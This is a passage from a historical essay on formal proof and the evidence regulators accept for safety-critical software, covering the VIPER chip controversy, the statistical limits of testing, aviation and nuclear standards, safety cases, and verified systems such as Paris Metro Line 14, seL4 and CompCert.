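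Later verifiers took up this idea and argued that a small proof checker could stand in for readers. One example is HOL, a proof system developed at Cambridge. The Cambridge computer scientist Avra Cohn explains in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1987) that HOL's programming language treats theorems as a special type of data, which only the procedures for axioms and rules of inference can produce. Users can write elaborate programs to search for a proof, and those programs may contain mistakes. A faulty search may find no theorem or a useless one, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the basic procedures and the language are sound.

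HOL did not keep the individual steps of a proof, so an outsider could not check them separately. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) therefore favoured K. Hanna's proposal that researchers agree on a standard format, which would let a machine at one site check proofs from another. She pointed out that checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.

A checker can verify the 20,000 unread lines, but it doesn't do everything a reader does. It would accept Hoare's theorem about division without flagging that the program never finishes when *y* is zero. The checker itself also needs to be examined, as the 2026 fault in Lean showed. Examining it is more practical than reading every proof, because everyone who uses it has a reason to look for faults and report them. De Millo and colleagues had themselves recommended general-purpose tools that become more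 reliable as more people study and reuse them.

Their boldest prediction was that no large, useful program would ever pass a verifier, but verified compilers and operating-system cores have since disproved it. The paper still draws criticism. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard picked it for a book of 46 classic computer science papers, a colleague complained of its "polemical overreach".

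### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that even a flawless proof concerns a program as an abstract object, while a running program is a physical process. He concluded that a proof could never guarantee how a program would perform on a real computer, just as geometry cannot establish that a particular table has square corners. Someone has to measure the table, and the conclusion is only probable however many measurements they take.

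Many computer scientists were furious, and ten wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer had misunderstood their field. Hoare had indeed made an exception for the electronics in 1969. Richard Clayton, a security researcher, reviewed the history of the dispute in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (Times Higher Education, 2002). He thought that a working programmer would find Fetzer's argument hair-splitting, but that De Millo and colleagues' argument still seemed right.

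People did make the kind of claim Fetzer attacked, though. At the time, advertisements for a British microprocessor called VIPER claimed "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. The project's leader, John Kershaw, later conceded in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) that Fetzer was right that nobody can strictly claim a mathematical proof of a physical device.

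Kershaw also explained why a proof is still worth having. Engineers can run two chips and compare their answers in case one wears out, but the comparison cannot reveal a design error that both chips share. A proof about the design deals with this kind of error. Fetzer was right about what a proof can establish, but an engineer could accept his whole argument and still want a proof for this reason.

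### A chip sold as proved

VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, designed it for systems whose failure could kill people. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, reasoned that human error causes most accidents and that computers in aircraft, chemical plants and reactors could prevent many of them, but that existing computers were not reliable enough to be in charge. VIPER was deliberately simple, with few instructions, and it stopped as soon as it detected an error.

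The designers described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level stated what each instruction does to the memory and the registers, the chip's small internal stores. The second split each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and carrying it out. The third described the chip's main blocks, including the unit that does arithmetic, and the fourth described the individual logic gates. RSRE planned to prove that each level matched the one above. Together these proofs would show that the arrangement of gates carried out the instructions correctly.

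The chain was never complete, as Brock and Hunt found when they went through it link by link:

| Link | What the researchers did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to phases | RSRE wrote a proof by hand, which turned out to be invalid; Cohn then completed a machine-checked proof of a corrected version | Any examination of the arithmetic |
| Phases to blocks | Cohn skipped the phases and worked out what the blocks do for each instruction | A proof that her results match the top level |
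| Blocks to gates | RSRE compared simulations, using more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and that the whole arithmetic unit is correct |

Cohn's first proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps. It uncovered several errors in the phase-level description. In one, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one the chip had just fetched. The designers had written that description only for the proof, so the error was not in the chips. This also shows that the proof was only loosely connected to the product. The manufacturers were already making chips when Cohn began, and she thought they had probably worked from different design documents. If so, a mistake in their documents might never have appeared in hers.

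Finishing the chain would have left other gaps, because the top-level description covered only normal instruction processing. It left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond, which Brock and Hunt considered important to safety. It also did not define VIPER's addition for numbers that may be negative, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program adds such numbers correctly.

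Cohn objected to how the chip's sellers described this work. She allowed that "a proof that the chip conforms" might be loose wording, but she wrote that another advertisement's claim of a proof for the gate-level design could be called false. She warned that the word "verified" must never "be allowed to confer a false sense of security". She disclaimed expertise in reliability, but guessed that correctness of this abstract kind still contributed fairly little to the safety of real systems.

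NASA commissioned the review from Brock and Hunt, who worked at Computational Logic, a Texas company. They interviewed the VIPER team in April 1989 and concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although engineers had checked it thoroughly in the ordinary sense. Hunt was not a neutral judge, because he had designed and verified a processor of his own, and the report repeatedly compares VIPER unfavourably with that processor's successor. But Cohn had reached much the same conclusion, and RSRE had paid for her work.

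The episode is also evidence against the claim that nobody reads verifications. RSRE had published the design, and outsiders studied it closely enough to find what was missing. VIPER's designers read Cohn's results carefully enough to question some that a typing error of hers had caused.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). By then the ministry had licensed a small company, Charter Technologies of Worcester, to sell the technology. Cohn's critical report went to RSRE in May, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989.

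In *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, Windley (1990) forwarded to other researchers a Computer Weekly article about what followed. According to the article, Teknis, an Australian company, was using VIPER in a A$12 million project to control railway signals and crossings. It learned of the criticism 18 months into its work with the chip and threatened to sue for misrepresentation. Marconi, which made VIPER circuits, had no commercial orders and was cutting back while it waited for the ministry to say what could be guaranteed about the chip. The ministry called the dispute "a matter of interpretation" of the words used to describe VIPER's dependability.

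Charter then sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. On 23 May 1991 another defence minister declined to say more to Parliament, citing the legal proceedings. According to Hansard (1991), he said that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER was "proved", but that it was still the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work and that nobody had found an error in its design. He added that the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system. Hansard records that Charter was in the hands of liquidators by 24 June. The suit ended without a hearing, so no court ruled on what "proof" means.

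The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues had speculated in 1987 that a court might one day have to make such a ruling. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) correctly concluded that the controversy exposed a fundamental disagreement over what proof means. But a judge might not have needed to resolve it. A misrepresentation case could have depended on what a reasonable buyer would take "proof" to mean, and whether the ministry had supplied it. Even the loosest definition, an argument that convinces competent readers, would have been a problem for the ministry, because Cohn, Brock and Hunt had read the argument and were not convinced.

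VIPER lost its customers' confidence without any known failure of the chip, much as the Reactor Safety Study had lost official backing before Three Mile Island. Both pieces of work were better than their later reputations. Brock and Hunt thought RSRE had specified VIPER's behaviour more thoroughly than conventional methods would allow, and the sellers would have had little to retract if they had claimed only that.

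### The ministry's own definition

On 5 April 1991, seven weeks before the minister's answer, the Ministry of Defence issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 on safety-critical software. In it, the ministry asked suppliers to use formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs. The standard distinguished a formal proof, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, from a "rigorous argument" of the kind mathematicians publish for their peers to review. The ministry preferred formal proof but accepted that it would take skilled staff a lot of time, so it allowed rigorous arguments as a weaker alternative.

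The distinction between formal proof and rigorous argument would have been useful to VIPER's sellers, who advertised their evidence as proof when most of it was rigorous argument at best. The standard defined "proof" for the ministry's own software contracts, which is all a buyer needs. It could not settle whether either kind of proof made software safer, or whether suppliers could afford one.

### Trust after mechanisation

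In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of these disputes based partly on interviews with participants, MacKenzie concluded that mechanising proof does not remove the need to trust collective human judgement. People must trust the checker and whoever wrote the specification instead of a mathematician's reasoning. VIPER's customers also had to trust the seller's account of what the proofs covered, which was wrong.

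In a harsher review, Clayton wrote that 50 years of work in the field had produced nothing of significant practical use and had done nothing to justify people's growing trust in computers. Yet software had not caused disasters on the scale that early advocates of proof had feared.

Hoare took up the puzzle in a 1994 talk in Edinburgh, "How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?", which he published two years later. He answered that programmers had done what other engineers do. They reviewed designs, chose tests carefully and corrected faults found in products already in use. They also over-engineered, for example by writing programs that check for errors that should never occur, a precaution Euclid's designers had thought unnecessary. Hoare found that proof had played only a small direct part, though he thought research on it had helped programmers better understand why their good habits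 worked.

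## What regulators accept as evidence for critical software, 1990s to 2010s

Hoare was explaining the reliability of software in general, but a regulator has to decide whether to approve a particular program before it enters service. By the early 1990s, software helped fly airliners and was about to take over the emergency shutdown of reactors. Aviation authorities still left it out of their one-in-a-billion calculations. Two papers published in 1993 showed why more testing could not be enough to fill this gap.

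### Three billion hours

If software fails at random, *r* times an hour on average, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*, a tester must run the software without a failure for long enough that a program with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. This takes about 3/*r* hours, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

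| Failure rate to rule out | Test on one copy | Test on ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 12 days |
| One in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 3.4 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 340 years |
| One in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 34,000 years |

The three million failure-free miles needed for the self-driving car come from the same formula.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that may have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even a test of 10,000 copies that stopped at the first failure would take 114 years on average, and NASA's budgets rarely allowed tests on more than ten copies.

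Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the test. Statisticians had models that predicted a program's reliability from the trend of earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

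Redundancy had lowered the calculated failure rate of hydraulic systems enough, so engineers tried it on software too. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each version gives one wrong answer in a million and the system needs an answer every second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that it could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they don't. Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent failures would explain. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places.

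An experiment can refute independence in this way but can't confirm it at the level aircraft need. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli said this left engineers in "a terrible bind". They could either accept a weaker safety target or give up measuring whether software met it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours without a failure, or get most of the confidence from a source other than the test.

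Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short review of the debate after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this but pointed out that someone must then vouch for the simulated inputs and for the program that decides whether each answer is right.

### Putting a proof into the calculation

A proof doesn't fit easily into a calculation of failure rates, because its conclusion is that a certain failure never happens. Assessors can instead estimate the probability of perfection, which is the probability that the software contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. If it is perfect, it contributes nothing to the risk. This gives a simple limit:

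chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect

Suppose assessors think there is a 1 per cent chance that a program is imperfect, and that an imperfect version would fail at most once in 10,000 hours. They would then estimate at most one failure in a million hours, a hundred times better than the tests alone could justify.

Perfection is even more useful over a long service life. If a fleet of 100 aircraft flies about ten million hours before it retires, software known to fail once in a million hours would fail about ten times. Software with a 99 per cent chance of perfection has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever failing, however long the fleet flies. Software known to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours, which nobody can test, would also give this fleet a 1 per cent chance of a failure, so being 99 per cent sure of perfection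 is as good over the fleet's life.

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argued that most of what regulators ask of programmers, such as reviews, bug fixes and proofs, makes it more likely that no dangerous fault remains. This work is not direct evidence of how often a faulty program would fail.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) considered a reactor with two separate shutdown systems, or channels, either of which can stop it. Channel A is complicated and will sometimes fail, while Channel B is so simple that it might be perfect. If both were complicated, assessors could not multiply their failure probabilities to find the chance of both failing, because both might fail on the same difficult demand.

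The multiplication works when channel B is possibly perfect. The shutdown can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that if B has any fault, it fails every time A does. The probability of a failed shutdown is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so A's failure on one demand is no evidence about B if assessors already know both probabilities. The limit is therefore the product of those two probabilities.

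In practice assessors don't know the probabilities, and their opinions about A and B may be connected. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the reactor, which would count against B as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability for mistakes common to both channels and assuming that any such mistake makes the whole system fail. They put it at one in 100,000. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the answer is

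10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one failed shutdown in 50,000 demands. If better engineering brought both channels to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. No proof about channel B can improve on that, because the remaining doubt is largely about whether the specification is right.

The calculation also assumes that the channels share almost no equipment and that the tests of channel A resemble real demands. Hardware failures need a separate calculation. Adding channel B increases the risk of unnecessary reactor shutdowns, since a fault in either channel can trigger one.

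### Who can say that software is 99 per cent likely to be perfect?

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of imperfection in a very simple, thoroughly verified channel could credibly lie between one in 100 and one in 10,000. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they use the most cautious figure in their example.

Assessors could in principle look at a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a method. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, a method would need 98 successes in a row. Each success would have to be a program that really was perfect, and the next program would have to be of the same kind as the others. There is no accepted way to measure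 that similarity. Littlewood and Strigini asked, for example, whether software for automatic landing resembles software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the idea using operating experience with earlier, similar systems, but the records are thin. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that formal methods had improved for 20 years while nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Such data would be the most useful evidence of what a proof is worth, and it seems strange that the field has not gathered it.

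Without it, the probability is an expert's opinion. The expert can support that opinion with reasons, such as how much of the system the proof covers, whether the proof extends to the machine code and the sensors, and how simple the design is. But a buyer would still be unwise to accept it from the company selling the software. The 1 per cent in the example is a modest claim, so it is easier to defend.

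Later mathematical work has loosened two of the requirements. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small it makes no practical difference. Littlewood and Povyakalo also found a way to combine the channels without assuming that opinions about them are independent. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in one claim and 90 per cent confident in the other can be 85 per cent confident in their product, because the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15. The mathematics doesn't supply the initial confidence levels, though, and regulators mostly settled on evidence that didn't require anyone to state them.

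### Aviation: rules for the process

In 1992 RTCA, an American standards body whose members come from industry and government, published DO-178B, a guide to developing aircraft software. Its European counterpart issued the same text, and American and European regulators accepted compliance with it as a way to gain approval. The guide sorts software into levels by the harm its failure could do, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

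The objectives concern how developers work. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and someone other than the programmer must do some of the checking. Level A has an especially strict rule that tests must show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys a brake only when the wheels are turning and the pilot has armed the system, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

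None of the objectives is a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the committee's explanation that it gave no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The general industrial standard IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the strictest targets.

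Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation's approach, saying that regulators demand a very low probability of failure, accept that nobody can demonstrate it, and then certify on other, insufficient grounds. They acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. They also found other engineers citing Littlewood and Strigini's paper to defend the rules, arguing that it is unfair to ask for an impossible demonstration.

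The safety record supports the rules more than Littlewood and Strigini's criticism suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident to a modern airliner has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. Developers achieved this mainly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal verification. The accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements.

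On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran short of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers managed the fuel, and control went to the one whose self-checks showed better health, but a fault stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was required to ignore that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Because the warning computer behaved as required, a proof that it met its requirements would have succeeded.

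This record makes it hard to argue that more proofs of code would have made aircraft much safer, though that conclusion may depend somewhat on how investigators classify a fault. In October 2008 an A330 had an accident off Australia because of a poor algorithm for filtering out false sensor readings. The fault belongs to the requirements if the designers specified that algorithm, but arguably to the software if programmers chose it.

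DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that developers might propose. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, allows a proof to replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it is false, and if the developer justifies every assumption. A developer who proves something about the source code must also show that it holds for the compiled machine code. Some tests on the actual computer remain compulsory. A proof can therefore save other work, but it doesn't entitle the developer to claim a lower failure rate or skip the analysis of the aircraft as a whole.

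### Reactors: Darlington and Sizewell B

A reactor's shutdown software is easier to test than an autopilot because it acts only on rare demands. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need to run about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible. Littlewood and Rushby think such tests can support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

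Canada's nuclear regulator required more than tests for the software that controlled the two separate shutdown systems at Ontario Hydro's Darlington station. In the late 1980s, after the regulator took advice from the computer scientist David Parnas, the utility had to inspect the code mathematically. One group wrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions. Another group worked out equivalent tables from the code, and a third checked that the two sets matched. Most of the work was done by hand, and it was closer to what Britain's Ministry of Defence would call a rigorous argument than to a formal proof. The inspection was slow and expensive, but the plant got permission to run. The regulator still required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software, because future changes would be too hard to check. Checking the existing version did not settle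 that concern, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had raised about program proofs in general.

Britain relied more on a backup system. Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that started up in 1995, has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code. According to Littlewood and Rushby, nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was entirely correct, so the requirement was no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. A much simpler backup, which used no software, could also shut down the reactor.

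The British inspectors asked for evidence of good development and for checks by people outside the development team. Those checks included a mathematical analysis of the code with MALPAS, a set of tools from the same Malvern laboratory as VIPER. Engineers also compared the machine code in the chips with the source code. This work gave the inspectors more confidence in the one-in-1,000 figure but did not lower it. The backup system was more likely than this software to be free of faults.

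The two systems together had a stricter target, which Littlewood and Strigini give as one failure in ten million demands. Even if the two probabilities could simply be multiplied, the backup would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands to meet it. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for failures with a common cause, so by Littlewood and Rushby's formula the target was out of reach by a factor of 100. Littlewood and Rushby think one in ten million could be a plausible estimate of common failures in such a simple arrangement, but they advise against relying on it. By 2011 the target for the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed new British reactor, was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because engineers had not become correspondingly better at demonstrating such figures.

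### The safety case

Sizewell B's evidence formed part of a safety case, a structured written argument that the plant was safe. The practice goes back to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which required operators to hold a site licence. The licence conditions required them to justify the plant's safety in writing. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain extended the requirement to offshore installations, and railways followed in 1994. Under this approach, the operator decides what needs to be shown and the regulator decides whether the argument is convincing, whereas aircraft developers work through a regulator's list of objectives.

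A modern safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for evidence to support directly. For the junction with two lamps, the main claim might be that cars from the two roads never meet in the middle. It could rest on three others:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps both lamps red for at least *s* seconds between greens | A machine-checked proof | Does the box on the pole run the program in the proof? |
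| Every vehicle clears the junction within *s* seconds | A survey of traffic | Did the survey include lorries from the quarry? |
| Each lamp shows the colour the controller sets | Failure records for the relays | Would anyone notice a relay stuck on green? |

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured cases, want every step to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The case for the junction fails this test, because all three claims could be true and two cars could still collide if a driver ran a red light. The engineers would have to add a claim about drivers, or weaken the main claim to cover only drivers who obey the lights.

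Bloomfield and Rushby also want the case to record each doubt, along with the argument that answers it or an admission that the risk remains. They then ask how safe the finished case shows the system to be and how confident anyone should be in that answer. The proof very strongly supports the claim about the controller but doesn't support the claims about lorries and relays. A reader can easily see this difference in the case, which would have helped VIPER's customers.

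The method's weakness is that the operator who writes the safety case wants it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as its main dangers. The 2006 fire that destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft, despite its safety case, became the standard example. A regulator who receives hundreds of pages of argument needs the time and expertise to look for what is missing.

### Machine learning in aircraft

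All these methods depend on someone being able to write down what the software should do. Machine-learning software gets its behaviour from training data, so a developer often can't trace that behaviour to requirements as DO-178C calls for. For example, nobody can fully specify which patterns of pixels show a runway.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on a replacement for the missing requirements. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects from developers. They must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent them. They must also test how well the system performs on new and disturbed inputs, and monitor it in service for changes in its performance or input data. EASA says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It also warns that pilots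 and controllers may trust such a system too much or too little, so it asks whether they can realistically perform their role when something goes wrong.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, to bring aviation into line with the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a generic framework for machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) adds that EASA wants to encourage controlled experiments where the risk is lower. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would write the framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. On 3 June 2026 it released draft technical guidance for consultation, which it had extended to more advanced automation and to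 systems that learn by trial and error. These documents are not yet a settled equivalent of DO-178C.

Formal methods have so far played a small part in this work. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods, supported by statistics, to check properties such as stability, which means roughly that a small change in the sensor readings cannot cause a large change in the estimate. A stable network can still give wrong answers, so this guarantee is much weaker than Hoare's theorem about division. They also chose an application where errors are less dangerous, since maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground.

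EASA's approach to tools is more favourable to proof. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. Small proof checkers are based on the same reasoning.

The same reasoning suggests putting a simple monitor next to a complicated network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this when developers can't explain how a component works, provided that checking its output is easier than producing it. The monitor can be simple enough to prove correct, which would support a claim of possible perfection. Its designers still have to decide what it should watch for and what happens when it raises an alarm. On the A340, for example, the designers had designed the warning computer to ignore an independent low-fuel monitor.

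## Verified systems in use and the faults found in them, 1998 to 2020

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found a lack of data on how reliable proofs are. Some of that data now exists, because a few verified systems have run for years and researchers have searched others for faults.

### A metro without drivers

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 as the city's first driverless line. RATP, the public company that runs the metro, already had reason to want proofs about its software because of SACEM, an earlier system that supervised trains on a suburban line. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that people began to worry about the safety of SACEM's software, which had more than 60,000 lines. Engineers worked with the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial to model the finished code mathematically. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them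 before SACEM entered passenger service in 1989.

The manufacturer, Matra Transport International, used Abrial's B method for Line 14 from the start. Developers begin with an abstract model that specifies what must always be true, for example that two trains are never in the same section of track. They add detail in steps until the model is concrete enough for a program to translate into code. At each step the tools generate small theorems, called proof obligations, which together show that the new version is consistent with the previous one. Matra's developers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Bonvoisin puts the Ada at 150,000 lines, perhaps because he counts differently.

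Software can prove most of these obligations automatically. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, gives the effort for later projects. One produced 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to help prove 3.3 per cent of them, about 1,400 theorems, which took 4.6 person-months. On New York's Canarsie line, developers spent 28 person-months putting the requirements into mathematical form and 9 on the proofs that needed human help.

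Line 14's developers reported no bugs in the proved software after the proofs were complete. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability. CLEARSY has an interest in making this claim because it sells the main tool for the B method, but it also quotes an RATP official who called the software "almost perfect the first time" in 1998. The line has carried more than a billion passengers, according to RATP's *Ligne 14 Heritage*.

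That record is good, but it cannot show an extremely low failure rate. If 20 trains ran 19 hours a day for 25 years without a dangerous software failure, they would have run for about 3.5 million hours, which supports a claim of roughly one failure per million hours. Any confidence beyond that has to come from the proof and the other precautions.

One of those precautions dealt with the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Line 14's software runs on a coded processor, which attaches a check to every value it handles. A simple version stores each number multiplied by 97. Adding two such numbers gives another multiple of 97, but a random hardware error produces a multiple only about one time in 97. Real codes are much longer, so fewer errors go undetected. When a value fails the check, the system can stop the train.

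The B proofs formed part of the safety case for Line 14, and RATP has learned to do such proofs itself. French rules have required an independent assessor for urban rail systems since 2002, but Bonvoisin writes that RATP still wanted to reach its own conclusions. Since 2010 its engineers have built mathematical models from suppliers' finished software and proved safety properties of those models, regardless of the supplier's own checks. VIPER's customers had no comparable way to check the seller's claims.

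RATP also tried the B method on the equipment that sets routes through junctions, but found it unsuitable there because the language was too unfamiliar to signalling engineers and no supplier used it for that purpose. RATP chose a different kind of model for this equipment and checked it with automatic tools.

### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. In 2009 its developers in Australia finished a proof that about 7,500 lines of its C code behave as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools for it. Fisher's *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs* lists some of the faults the proof rules out, such as buffer overflows and the use of memory that a program has already released.

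In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, the team completed another proof, showing that seL4 can stop separate programs from passing information to each other. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes a leak that this proof missed. Murray had led the proof, and his team had warned that it would miss a leak through any part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Their example was someone moving seL4 to a new processor and forgetting to clear an extra register. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the very processor for which they had verified seL4. The kernel did not clear a marker that the processor uses to coordinate access to shared memory, so one program could have used it to signal to another.

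The theorem was still true of the team's model, which left out the marker. The team then used proof to look for more such leaks, working from a much more detailed processor model that other researchers had tested against real chips.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Its main theorem is that the translated program behaves as the source code specifies. Xavier Leroy, who led the work in France, estimated in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years. The German engine maker MTU later adopted CompCert for software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants, where a compiler error could introduce a fault even if the source code was correct.

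CompCert also underwent an unusually fair test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. Shared mistakes of the kind Knight and Leveson found could have hidden bugs from this method, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

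In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. The widely used GCC and LLVM accounted for 79 and 202 of these. In CompCert, they found six faults that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, the part that reads the C source, which nobody had verified. One concerned this function:

return -1 <= (1 && x);

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so -1 is smaller and the function should return 1, meaning "true", but the code CompCert generated returned 0. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

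Two more faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them. Yang and colleagues also made CompCert crash a handful of times.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no faults in its middle stage, which rearranges code to make it faster. The same test found faults in that stage of every other compiler. CompCert was smaller than GCC and LLVM and used fewer methods of speeding up code, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the comparison is some of the best evidence that proof prevents faults.

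### Drones and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether such methods could keep attackers out of vehicles. It began in 2012 under Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that anyone in the programme could use. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The verified components included seL4.

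At the start of DARPA's HACMS programme, a team of professional hackers easily hijacked the original quadcopter, but eighteen months later the same team could not break into the rebuilt version. The seL4 developers' group also worked on Army ground vehicles, including a robot and a heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. DARPA says parts of the US government, the defence industry and commercial companies have adopted the programme's tools. In 2023 it named HACMS its most influential programme from ten years earlier.

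The comparison between the two quadcopters is persuasive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of proof, because researchers also wrote code in safer languages, generated some of it automatically and separated the vehicle's systems from one another. The hackers found numerous vulnerabilities over the course of the programme, and their failure to break into one version doesn't prove that it had none. DARPA had also funded the programme it was judging.

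### Three distributed systems

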